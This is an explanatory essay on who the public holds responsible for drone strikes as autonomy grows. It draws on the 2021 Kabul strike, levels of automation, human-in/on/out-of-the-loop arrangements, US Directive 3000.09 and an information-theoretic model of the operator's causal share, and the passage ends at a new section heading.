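# Who the public holds responsible for drone strikes as weapons become more autonomous

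## Armed drones, the people behind them, and what it means to hold someone responsible

An armed drone is an aircraft that carries weapons but no pilot. A crew on the ground flies the best-known type, the American MQ-9 Reaper, over a satellite link and fires its missiles. Other machines called drones can find and attack a target by themselves once launched. When a strike kills the wrong people, the public has to decide who is responsible, and the answer may depend on how much of the work a human did. Responsibility can be hard to settle even when humans made every decision, as they did in the 2021 Kabul strike.

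### The strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021

In the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, US forces fired a Hellfire missile from a drone at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. They killed ten civilians, seven of them children. They had mistaken the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, for an Islamic State attacker. He worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group.

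Three days earlier, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces expected another attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, then the head of US Central Command, described what happened next in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). More than 60 pieces of intelligence arrived in 36 hours, some contradictory, with repeated references to a white Corolla. As many as six Reapers were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K when Ahmadi's car pulled up there at 8:52 a.m. Two men got out and collected a bag. The drone crews followed the car for the next eight hours.

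Much of what they saw had an innocent explanation. The compound was most likely the home of Ahmadi's boss, who had asked him to pick up a laptop, and the "explosives" that men loaded into the car that afternoon were probably water canisters, the NZ Herald reported.

Several people took part in the decision to fire. Analysts and drone operators at a base in Qatar, working together as a "strike cell", interpreted the video and the intelligence reports. McKenzie had delegated the authority to strike to the cell's commander some days before. Major General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the ground forces at the airport, asked several questions and agreed with the decision. The rules of engagement required "reasonable certainty" that the target was legitimate and that no civilians would be harmed. The operators scanned the courtyard for a few minutes and saw one man besides the driver. Seconds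 after the launch, they saw other figures approaching the car, but it was too late to stop the missile.

When a reporter asked McKenzie who ordered the strike, he said it was the strike cell commander. The NZ Herald reported that the team acted "ultimately with the approval of Donahue". Both accounts may be accurate, since an officer can have the authority to order a strike and still want a senior officer's agreement before using it. Military officials declined to give the strike cell commander's name or rank, so the public could not identify the person with the most direct authority over the strike.

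Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom were directly involved. He found no violation of law, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021; CIVCAS means civilian casualties). He attributed the deaths to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though Said told reporters, including Stars and Stripes (2021), that a viewer would have had to look hard to notice. He called the strike "an honest mistake" and left any discipline to the chain of command.

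McKenzie had by then declared himself "fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome". The defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked him and one other general to advise on whether anyone should be held accountable, and according to CBS News their recommendations included no action against anyone. In December, Baldor (2021), in *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*, reported the final decision that no troops would be disciplined.

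The family fared little better with compensation. Officials promised condolence payments that autumn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. pledges to pay relatives of Afghan civilians killed in drone strike* (2021), but they still had not paid when The Intercept published *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023). Some three years after the strike, Ghassim's *Kabul Drone Strike Survivors Give First Interview in the U.S* found several of the relatives living in the United States on food stamps, still unpaid. They had at least received an apology. Most civilian victims of the 2001–2021 war have had no justice, reparation or even acknowledgement, according to a United Nations statement reported in AFP's *Afghanistan war victims left 'without justice', UN says* (2026).

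### Who might be responsible

The operator is the person who pilots, approves or supervises the drone during the mission. In the Kabul strike, the operators were the crew members who searched the courtyard and released the missile. They acted on other people's reading of the situation, but they were the last people who could have seen the child.

A commander is the officer who orders the mission or decides to deploy the system. In the Kabul strike, that could mean at least three people: the one who held the authority, the one who concurred and the one who had delegated. Survey questions usually need a single "commander", which is simpler than the chain of command behind this strike.

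Intelligence analysts tell the operator what the car is, and Said placed the main failure close to them. In a briefing covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, he said that the intelligence itself was probably sound and that the mistake was tying it to one particular house and car. According to the same briefing, the support teams operating the drones could add context for the strike cell only through a secure chat.

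That detail shifts attention from individuals to the state that set up the procedures. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticised Said's findings as too narrow, because he repeatedly warned against drawing lessons from this "very unique" strike for the drone programme as a whole. The timing supports this criticism. McKenzie spoke of "extreme time pressure", but in the same briefing he insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", and it followed eight hours of watching one car. If careful people following the procedure for that long still mistook an aid worker for a bomber, then much of the fault lies with the procedure and whoever wrote it.

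The published findings contain nothing about the companies that built the Reaper and the missile, and there was no reason to include them, since both weapons worked as designed. The maker's position changes when software takes over the analyst's job. If a program had matched the Corolla to the intelligence and classified the courtyard as clear, the programmers who wrote it and the people who chose its training data would have contributed to the mistake that Said described.

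The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. It would be odd to blame a Reaper for the Kabul deaths, just as it would be odd to blame a rifle. People disagree about whether it would be less odd to blame a machine that picked the target. Some philosophers think such a machine would create a "responsibility gap", a harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. Survey researchers have mostly set this dispute aside and included the machine among the possible answers to see whether people choose it.

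### Piloted drones and autonomous weapons

The Kabul drone was a remotely piloted Reaper. A Reaper can hold its course on autopilot, but a large number of people were involved in the strike. They watched the drone's video and decided that the car was a threat, and one of them fired.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It differs from a Reaper in who or what selects the targets, which cannot be seen from the outside. The same airframe could in principle operate with a human approving each strike, only supervising, or taking no part.

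News reports call all of these "drones", which is a problem for anyone who surveys the public. A respondent who reads "a drone struck the house" may picture a pilot at a screen or a robot finding and attacking targets on its own, and will assign responsibility accordingly. Unless the researcher specifies what the human did, two people may give opposite answers simply because they imagined different weapons.

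### Four judgements that share a word

The word "responsible" has several meanings. McKenzie called himself fully responsible for a missile he did not fire, though investigators found no crime and his superiors imposed no penalty. He presumably meant that the strike happened under his command. Survey respondents who are asked "how responsible is the commander?" will answer with that meaning or one of several others in mind, so it helps to separate four questions.

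- Who carried out the action? An operator who fires on a car that analysts have wrongly identified has carried out the strike, even if the analysts deserve most of the blame.
- Who caused the harm? The request to pick up a laptop probably helped to cause the Kabul deaths, since it seems to have brought Ahmadi's car to the compound under surveillance, but his boss neither attacked anyone nor did anything wrong.
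- Who is morally to blame? A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded district, knowing that it cannot tell children from fighters, is to blame for what follows even if he is asleep when it fires.
- Who is legally liable? One can accept Said's finding that nobody broke the law and still blame the strike cell for having, in the words of a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, seen "what they wanted to see".

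The first of these, attribution of the action, is a judgement about what happened, and a person can make it without thinking that anyone did wrong. Blame adds a moral judgement. The two often occur together, so a questionnaire can mix them up without anybody noticing, but an answer about one is poor evidence about the other. If 70% of respondents say that the machine carried out a strike, it does not follow that 70% blame the machine, or that they excuse the operator.

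A survey of blame does not show what a court would decide. Legal liability depends on statutes, jurisdiction and who can sue whom, and most respondents know little about these. Brian Finucane, a former State Department adviser, told Ghassim that it is very difficult to sue the US government over harm in a conflict. The condolence payments that officials promised to the Ahmadi family would not have counted as an admission of fault. Public opinion can still put pressure on such arrangements.

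### How researchers put the question to the public

Survey researchers want to know what happens to these judgements when the deaths stay the same but the human's part shrinks. A survey could describe three versions of a strike like the one in Kabul, with the same victims, mistake and setting. In the first, an operator approves the shot; in the second, the operator only watches while the weapon chooses and fires; in the third, nobody is watching. Researchers can then ask whether people name a different party as the one who struck, whether they blame the operator less, and, if so, whether they blame someone else more or just assign less blame overall. The underlying question is whether people's answers reflect how much control the operator really had.

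Researchers usually use a vignette experiment. They write several versions of a short story that differ in one detail, and a computer randomly assigns each respondent a version. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics, attitude to the military and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If people who read about an autonomous drone blame the operator less than people who read about a piloted one, the changed detail is the likely reason. Asking people for their views on autonomous weapons cannot establish this, because those who like the technology may differ from those who fear it in many other ways.

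One weakness of the method is that changing one detail can change what readers assume about others. A reader told that a drone is autonomous may also assume that it is newer, more accurate or harder to switch off, and the answers will reflect those assumptions. A paragraph about invented victims also leaves out most of what makes people angry in real life. Within three hours of the Kabul strike, analysts believed it had killed three children, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Three days after the strike, the top US general was still calling it "righteous". Some of the public's blame in a real case is for conduct of that kind, which can't be measured with a story that ends at the explosion.

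The format of a survey question can make a small change in opinion look large. A forced choice makes respondents pick a single answer, such as "the operator" or "the drone", and produces percentages that add up to 100. A rating scale asks how much blame each party deserves, say from 0 to 100, so all parties can score high or all can score low. If every respondent gave the operator 60 points and the machine 55, they would all pick the operator in a forced choice. If a small change in the story then lowered the operator's score to 54, they would all pick the machine, so a six-point shift would move the machine's share from 0% to 100%. Real respondents vary, so real swings are less extreme, but a large change in forced-choice results can still reflect a modest change in what people think. A forced choice also hides shared blame, because a vote for the machine looks the same whether the respondent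 thinks the operator is blameless or nearly as much to blame.

Ratings bring their own difficulty, which is that one study uses a seven-point scale and the next uses a hundred. To compare them, researchers often report Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average):

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

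If readers rate the operator's blame at 5.0 out of 7 on average in the piloted version and 4.4 in the autonomous version, with a standard deviation of 1.5, then d is 0.6 / 1.5, or 0.4. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Those labels can mislead, because even a "large" effect leaves the two groups overlapping a good deal. If the answers follow a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the group with the higher average gives the higher rating about 56% of the time when d is 0.2, about 64% when it is 0.5 and about 71% when it is 0.8. If the groups did not differ, the figure would be 50%. An effect's size is also different from its statistical significance, which concerns whether chance alone could easily have produced the difference. With 5,000 people in each group, a d of 0.05 will usually pass a significance test,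 even though a difference that small would matter to almost nobody. And d describes only the gap between two groups, not how high or low their ratings are. A drop in an operator's average blame from 6.5 to 5.9 on that seven-point scale gives the same d of 0.4 as a drop from 2.5 to 1.9, though most people blame the first operator heavily in both versions and the second hardly at all.

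## What the operator does at each degree of autonomy

The usual terms for the human's part in a drone strike come from a fighter pilot's account of how people make decisions in combat and from engineering research on remotely controlled machines.

### Boyd's OODA loop

John Boyd was a US Air Force pilot who flew F-86 Sabres in the Korean War and later taught air combat in Nevada. He wanted to explain why Sabre pilots had done so well against the Soviet-built MiG-15, which climbed faster and could fly higher. The Air Force claimed to have shot down about ten MiGs for every Sabre it lost, though later estimates are much lower. Boyd credited the Sabre's bubble canopy, which gave its pilot a better view, and its hydraulic controls, which let him switch more quickly from one manoeuvre to the next. After a few switches, the MiG pilot was reacting to a manoeuvre the Sabre pilot had already ended.

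In long briefings to military audiences from the mid-1970s, Boyd turned this into a general account of conflict as a four-step cycle, the OODA loop.

- Observe: the pilot takes in information, such as a glint above the horizon.
- Orient: he works out what it means. He draws on his training, experience and expectations to conclude that the glint is a MiG and that its pilot has not seen him.
- Decide: he chooses what to do. Boyd also called this step a hypothesis, because the pilot cannot be sure that his choice will work.
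- Act: he carries out the choice, which tests the hypothesis. The result changes what he sees next, and the cycle starts again.

Boyd cared most about orientation in the OODA loop, though people often reduce the loop to a lesson about speed. In his fullest diagram, from the mid-1990s, arrows run from orientation back to observation and straight to action. Expectations affect what a person notices, and a well-trained person can go from recognising a situation to acting on it without a deliberate decision. Eight hours of observation did not save the driver in Kabul, because the crews read each new stop as further evidence that he was a bomber.

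In Boyd's cockpit, one man performed all four steps, so there was little doubt about who had decided. In the Kabul strike, cameras and crews observed, analysts did much of the orienting, the strike cell commander decided, and an operator released the missile. With more autonomy, software takes over some of these steps, and the three arrangements in this section differ in which ones.

### Supervisory control

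Engineers use "loop" more literally, for a signal that comes back to where it started. In a heating system, a thermometer measures the temperature, a controller compares it with the setting and switches the boiler on, and the warmer room changes the next measurement. A driver completes the same kind of loop with their eyes and hands, and this is the original sense of having a human "in the loop".

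In the 1960s Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied a case in which direct steering works badly. A person on Earth who moves a robot arm on the Moon sees the result about two and a half seconds later, because the radio signal has to travel there and back. In experiments with similar delays, operators learned to make a small movement, stop and wait. Sheridan and his colleague William Ferrell proposed sending the arm a goal instead of a series of movements. The arm would use its own sensors to reach the goal while the human watched and stepped in when necessary. They called this way of operating a machine supervisory control.

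*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a diagram by Sheridan as an example of a real human in the loop. In the diagram, a sensor, a controller and a motor form a loop that can run with nobody present. A longer circuit connects this loop to a human who can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine.

Sheridan later listed five jobs for the supervisor: planning the task, programming the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. The list is useful for thinking about weapons because it includes work done before and after the machine acts. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon and then loses contact with it can no longer monitor it or intervene, but they have still planned the attack and programmed the weapon.

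In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation in a report on undersea vehicles. The scale is best known in a slightly later wording, which is roughly as follows.

1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
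6. It gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if the human asks.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if its own program calls for it.
10. It acts and ignores the human.

For weapons, the important boundary is between levels 5 and 6. The computer does nearly the same work at both levels, finding the target, recommending a strike and controlling the missile. But it needs a human's permission to strike at level 5, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead unless a human objects.

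A single number describes a drone crudely, because the drone might fly itself at level 10 while its missile stays at level 1. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this by dividing a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision) and giving each its own level of automation. The four functions match the OODA steps fairly well.

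| OODA step | Function in the 2000 model | In a drone strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | Gathering information | Cameras pick up a moving vehicle |
| Orient | Analysing information | A person or a program concludes that the vehicle is a threat |
| Decide | Deciding what to do | A person or a program chooses to strike it, and not to warn it or wait |
| Act | Carrying out the decision | The missile leaves the drone |

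The two models correspond least closely in the second row. Boyd's orientation includes culture, habit and expectation, which influence all the other steps, while "analysing information" could describe a fairly simple calculation. The models also have different purposes. Boyd wanted to explain how one side beats another, and the engineers wanted to help designers choose what to automate. Parasuraman and his co-authors thought that designers could automate the gathering and analysis of information heavily if the system was reliable, but should be more cautious about automating decisions when mistakes are costly. That advice depends on analysis and decision being easy to separate, which is difficult when labelling a vehicle "probable car bomb" already largely settles the decision to hit it.

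### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of weapons usually compress all this into three arrangements.

- Human-in-the-loop: the weapon strikes only after a human approves that strike. This covers the first five levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.
- Human-on-the-loop: the weapon strikes by itself unless a supervising human stops it. This is level 6.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: once activated, the weapon selects and strikes targets with no human able or expected to intervene. This covers levels 7 to 10, because a human who hears about a strike afterwards cannot prevent it.

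*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) defines the arrangements in much the same way for aircraft and spacecraft in general. It recommends keeping a human in the loop when there are long gaps between decisions, as in planning a route. It recommends putting the human on the loop when people may be too slow or do not need to approve everything, and out of the loop when regular communication is impossible.

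Their description of a human in the loop also requires the operator to know what state the system is in and have time to evaluate its recommendation. An operator who gets three seconds to approve a strike doesn't meet these requirements, even though the usual definition would count that operator as in the loop.

### One strike under the three arrangements

Suppose a drone circles above the only road to a military base, looking for vehicle bombs. A pickup truck passes the last turn-off, 1,800 metres from the gate, at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), so it will reach the gate in 120 seconds. The base's rules require any strike to hit at least 300 metres from the gate, a point the truck reaches after 100 seconds. The drone's missile takes 20 seconds to arrive and nobody can recall it, so it must launch within 80 seconds. The software needs the first 10 seconds to classify the truck, which leaves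 70 seconds to decide whether to strike.

The software's classification is wrong. The driver is a farmer who has missed the turn-off, and two children are sitting among the sacks in the back. The children become visible on the video after 50 seconds, when the drone circles behind the truck.

| Time since detection | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Human-out-of-the-loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
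| 0 seconds (observe) | Software detects the truck and alerts the operator, who sees live video | Software detects the truck and alerts the operator, who sees live video | Software detects the truck; nobody is watching |
| 0–10 seconds (orient) | Software labels the truck a probable bomb; the operator sees the label, a confidence score and the distance to the gate | Software labels the truck a probable bomb; the operator sees the label, a confidence score and the distance to the gate | Software labels the truck a probable bomb; nobody sees the label |
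| From 10 seconds (decide) | The operator has 70 seconds to press "approve" | The operator has 70 seconds to press "stop" | Software selects a strike at once; no human has any time |
| Launch (act) | When the operator approves, up to 80 seconds | At 80 seconds, unless the operator has pressed "stop" | At 10 seconds |
| If the operator does nothing | No strike; the truck reaches the gate at 120 seconds | The missile hits the truck at 100 seconds | The missile hits the truck at 30 seconds |

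An attentive operator can save the children in both versions, by withholding approval when in the loop or by pressing "stop" when on the loop. The operator has the same video and the same 70 seconds in each, and the children are visible for 30 seconds before the last moment to launch.

The two arrangements lead to different outcomes when the operator does not respond, perhaps because another alert takes their attention or they cannot decide. If the operator is in the loop, the strike does not happen, and the family survives even though nobody noticed the children. The strike goes ahead if the operator is on the loop, and the family dies.

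If the truck had really carried a bomb, an operator in the loop who failed to respond would have let it reach the gate, whereas with an operator on the loop, the weapon would have stopped it without a response. A military that puts its operators on the loop accepts more wrongful strikes in exchange for fewer missed attacks. That can be reasonable for a ship under missile attack, because no one is aboard the missiles and delay could kill the crew. It is much harder to defend on a road that farmers use, where a mistaken strike could kill them.

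Seventy seconds for one truck is also generous. If ten vehicles appeared at once, the same operator would have an average of seven seconds for each. With the operator in the loop, any vehicle they did not get to would go unharmed, but with the operator on the loop, the drone would attack each of those vehicles that the software had labelled a bomb, until its missiles ran out. Operators under such pressure may also go along with the software's recommendation, which is called automation bias, and their approval would then reflect less independent judgement than it appears to.

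If the radio link fails, the drone does what it would do if the operator stayed silent. A drone that needs approval will hold its fire, but one that the operator can only veto will fire on schedule unless its designers have programmed it to stop when it loses contact. Jamming can therefore take the operator out of the loop in the middle of a mission. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons tried to prevent something similar by barring drones that need a human to select the target from picking a new one on their own if communications fail.

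In the out-of-the-loop version, the missile hits the truck 20 seconds before the children would have become visible. Designers could make the software wait, but that would help only if it could recognise children and was programmed to hold fire when it detected them. A human still chose the road, the hours and the kind of vehicle to attack, and activated the weapon, but did so earlier that day, before the farmer missed his turning and without knowing that he existed.

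### The categories in US policy

The US military classifies its weapons by a similar test. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines three relevant terms.

- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
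- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

The US Congressional Research Service (2026) translates "semi-autonomous" as a human in the loop, "supervised" as a human on the loop, and "fully autonomous" as a human out of the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 version of the policy, pointed out that US defence policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop".

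The Pentagon's terms also do not match these degrees of autonomy exactly. Its definition of an autonomous weapon explicitly includes supervised ones, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), so the on-the-loop drone above the farmer's road counts as autonomous although a human can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon does not need a human to approve each strike. Once the operator has selected the target, the directive allows the weapon to track it and time the shot.

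These definitions depend on the operator's role in choosing the target, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A heat-seeking missile that steers itself after launch is semi-autonomous because a human chose the aircraft it is chasing. Human Rights Watch (2023) puts remotely operated armed drones in the same category, which would include the Reaper used in Kabul.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. News reports sometimes wrongly describe the directive as a ban on weapons that fire without human approval, or as a guarantee of human control. A commander who carefully chose the road and the hours for the out-of-the-loop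 drone might well satisfy the requirement.

There is no formal definition of an "appropriate" level of judgement. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. Tan reads the directive as showing that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly.

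Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before deployment, but semi-autonomous weapons generally do not. Developers therefore have a reason to describe a borderline weapon as one whose targets a human selects.

These definitions changed little between 2012 and 2023 but may no longer be current. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, described the new version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as the first major update, while Human Rights Watch found that it did not radically change the policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about a rapid rewrite,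 including one that would reduce the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* noted that an earlier order on military AI had implied a reassessment of the department's restraints. The deadline passed on 3 September, and as of December 2026 it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text.

### Where the labels mislead

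How freely a weapon moves doesn't show whether it needs an operator's approval to fire. An "autonomous drone" in a news report may be autonomous only in flight. It may take off, search a valley and follow a car for hours with nobody steering, but be unable to fire until an operator approves. The Phalanx, a gun that many navies mount on their ships, can't travel by itself, but in its automatic mode it detects incoming missiles and shoots at them without an operator's approval.

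The SGR-A1 shows that even specialists can disagree about how autonomous a weapon is. It is a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin, a South Korean company, developed in the 2000s for the border with North Korea. Its cameras detect intruders, and it can demand a password before anyone fires. In 2007 the magazine IEEE Spectrum quoted a Samsung engineer as saying that a human should make the final decision to shoot, but reported that the gun had an automatic mode in which it could make that decision itself. In 2010 a company spokesman told Stars and Stripes that the robots could watch automatically but could not fire automatically.

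Both accounts could be true if the company built the automatic mode and later removed it, or if it was describing different versions. The SGR-A1 has a human in the loop when that mode is off. When it is on, the human is on the loop if a guard is watching and can stop the gun, and otherwise out of the loop. The US directive classifies weapons like this by what they can do, so a semi-autonomous mode doesn't exempt a weapon from the senior review if it also has an autonomous one.

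Another difficulty arises when an operator selects a target well before the weapon reaches it. The directive's examples of a "specific target group" include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at such a formation 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft has found it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking targets that a human selected, and whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if they break the laws of war. The drones were semi-autonomous at launch and arguably became autonomous on the way, although their software did not change.

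The labels also focus on the moment of firing, though software may have done the important work earlier. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from 2026, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. Suppose a program searches thousands of hours of video of a city, lists suspicious vehicles and assigns one of them to an ordinary piloted drone. The pilot approves the strike, so a human is in the loop by any definition. But the pilot decided only whether to hit that vehicle, after the program had selected it from all the others in the city.

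Wilson and colleagues go further and argue that people should mostly stop using the phrase "human in the loop" for AI systems that make or recommend decisions. They think it encourages "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, where a company or agency mentions a human to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. The phrase lends itself to this because it has two meanings. Keeping someone "in the loop" means giving them information, usually without expecting anything in return, while a control loop is a circuit in which instructions flow back and change what the machine does. A person can therefore be kept informed about a system without being able to change what it does.

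The drone support teams in the Kabul strike were only in the information loop. They could pass on context by chat, but others decided whether to fire. By contrast, an operator with the only "approve" button has complete control over the launch, but has almost no basis for using it well if they see only a dot on a map and the words "probable vehicle bomb".

Part of the critique applies less to drones than to other systems. Wilson and colleagues write about AI decision systems in general, such as those in healthcare and finance, and object that these contain no real loop because the decision does not routinely flow back to the sources of the information. An armed drone does have a loop, with an operator somewhere in it. Its camera films the truck, its controls respond, and the camera then films the result. The objection applies much better to the program that produces the list of vehicles.

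The confusion between being informed and being in control affects drones as much as anything else, though. Wilson and colleagues want descriptions of these systems to state who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has a meaningful effect. A survey question that mentions only "a human in the loop" leaves most of this out.

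## How much of the outcome the operator really decides

An operator whose approval is required for every strike can stop any of them, but may rarely change the outcome. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to measure how much such an operator contributes.

### The Responsibility Quantification model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish role responsibility (the duties an organisation gives someone) from causal responsibility (how much that person actually contributes to the outcome). Their model measures only causal responsibility.

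The model divides the work into the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used. The machine and the human each take their own readings, estimate what they are looking at and choose an action, and each may see some of the other's results. In a drone strike, the operator would see the software's label for a vehicle and combine it with the video. The design of the system then determines how their two choices are combined into a decision to strike or not. To apply the model to a weapon, an analyst needs to know how common real targets are, how well the human and the machine can each recognise them, how each weighs a wrongful strike against a missed target, and who has the final say.

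The operator's share of the outcome is then a ratio:

share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, Y is everything the machine sensed, concluded and recommended, and H is entropy, a measure in bits of how hard something is to predict. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, an event that happens 99 times in 100 has about 0.08, and a certainty has 0. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all possible results, where p is the probability of each.

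H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the drone will strike for somebody who knows nothing about the particular case. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains for somebody who has seen all of the machine's work but not what the operator did. The operator's share is 0 if this second person can always predict whether the drone will strike, and 1 if seeing the machine's work doesn't help them predict it.

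### A worked example

Suppose that the software recommends a strike for half of the vehicles it examines, and that the operator overrules it with the same probability p whether or not it recommends a strike. The drone then strikes half of the vehicles whatever p is, because 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p = 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the only uncertainty left is whether the operator overruled it, so the operator's share is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

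| How often the operator overrules the machine | Operator's share |
| --- | --- |
| Half the time (p = 0.5) | 1 |
| One time in ten (p = 0.1) | 0.47 |
| One time in a hundred (p = 0.01) | 0.08 |
| Never (p = 0) | 0 |
| Always (p = 1) | 0 |

The share differs from the percentage of decisions that the operator changes. An operator who overrules one recommendation in ten has a share of almost a half, because entropy gives a lot of weight to rare surprises. In the last row, the operator reverses every outcome by always doing the opposite of what the machine recommends. The share is still zero, because the formula measures only how unpredictable the outcome is to someone who knows the recommendation, and that person could predict it perfectly.

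Because real operators do not overrule the machine at random, Douer and Meyer also calculated the share for an ideal operator, who optimally combines the machine's label with independent information. They assumed that one object in five was a real target. They measured the ability of the human and the machine by "sensitivity", the gap between the average readings for a target and for a harmless object, in standard deviations. When the machine's sensitivity was more than twice the operator's, the operator's share fell below 20%, and at more than three times it was close to zero. When the two were equally able, the share was 40–60% if both were accurate and 60–80% if both were poor, because an operator has little reason to follow a poor machine.

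Disagreement about values raised the operator's share again. With a machine three times as sensitive as the human, the share was under 10% if the operator and the designers weighed mistakes alike, but 40–50% if their thresholds for calling something a target differed by more than a factor of ten. If an operator thinks killing a farmer is much worse than the designers assumed, the operator has good reason to reject some recommendations, even from an excellent classifier.

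### Approval and veto

The model assigns the same share of the outcome to an operator in the loop and an operator on the loop, because both have the same information and can always override the machine. They differ only in whether the operator must act to approve a strike or to veto it. If the operator makes the same choices in time, the same vehicles are hit in both cases.

Douer and Meyer get this result by ignoring time, as they acknowledge, but the two arrangements above the farmer's road differ in timing. Suppose the software again recommends striking half of the vehicles. The operator agrees with every recommendation but misses one strike alert in five. With the operator on the loop, the drone strikes those vehicles anyway, so the recommendation predicts every outcome and the operator's share is 0. With the operator in the loop, each missed alert prevents a strike, and the operator's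 share is about 0.37, all of it due to inattention.

### What the share leaves out

The formula counts any unpredictable departure from the machine's advice as influence, whether it comes from inattention, a coin toss or good judgement. An operator who studies the video of every vehicle and rightly agrees each time has a share of 0, the same as one who approves without looking. Only the careful operator would have caught a mistake, but the share does not reflect this difference if the machine makes no mistakes during the study period.

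For the same reason, a small share does not make an operator useless. Douer and Meyer conclude that simplistic demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". "Misleading" seems fair, but "futile" is too strong. An operator who overrules the machine once in a hundred cases has a share of about 8%, but is well worth having if that one decision prevents a strike on a truck with children in the back.

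An operator with a share near zero may still be to blame for agreeing to work with a weapon they knew to be unreliable, so the share does not measure moral blame. The rest of the outcome cannot be attributed to the machine alone, because its programmers and the commander also contributed.

The biggest difficulty for anyone investigating a particular strike is that the share is an average over many cases. It requires conditions to stay stable, and one strike does not reveal how often the operator would have chosen differently. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two other scores for single events in which the human chose the action. (If the machine acted entirely by itself, they put the human's contribution at zero.)

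One score measures how much of the information behind the decision came from the operator's own observations rather than from the machine. It compares the probabilities a rational person would have assigned knowing everything the operator knew with those they would have assigned from the machine's information alone and from the operator's observations alone. The score is 0 if the operator's observations made no difference and 1 if the machine's information made no difference.

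The other score rates how reasonable the action was:

reasonableness = e^(U(chosen action) − U(best action))

U is expected utility, the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. The best available action scores 1, and an action whose expected utility is 2 units lower scores e⁻², or about 0.14. These scores depend heavily on the scale used for the values. If an investigator multiplied every value by ten, the 0.14 would fall to almost zero, even though the investigator had learned nothing new about the strike.

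Even so, the two scores separate cases that the average mixes together. An operator who approved the strike on the farmer's truck after seeing only the label "probable bomb" contributed almost nothing to the analysis, but may have acted reasonably. An operator who saw the children and approved the strike anyway would score very low on reasonableness.

### How people use a machine's advice in the laboratory

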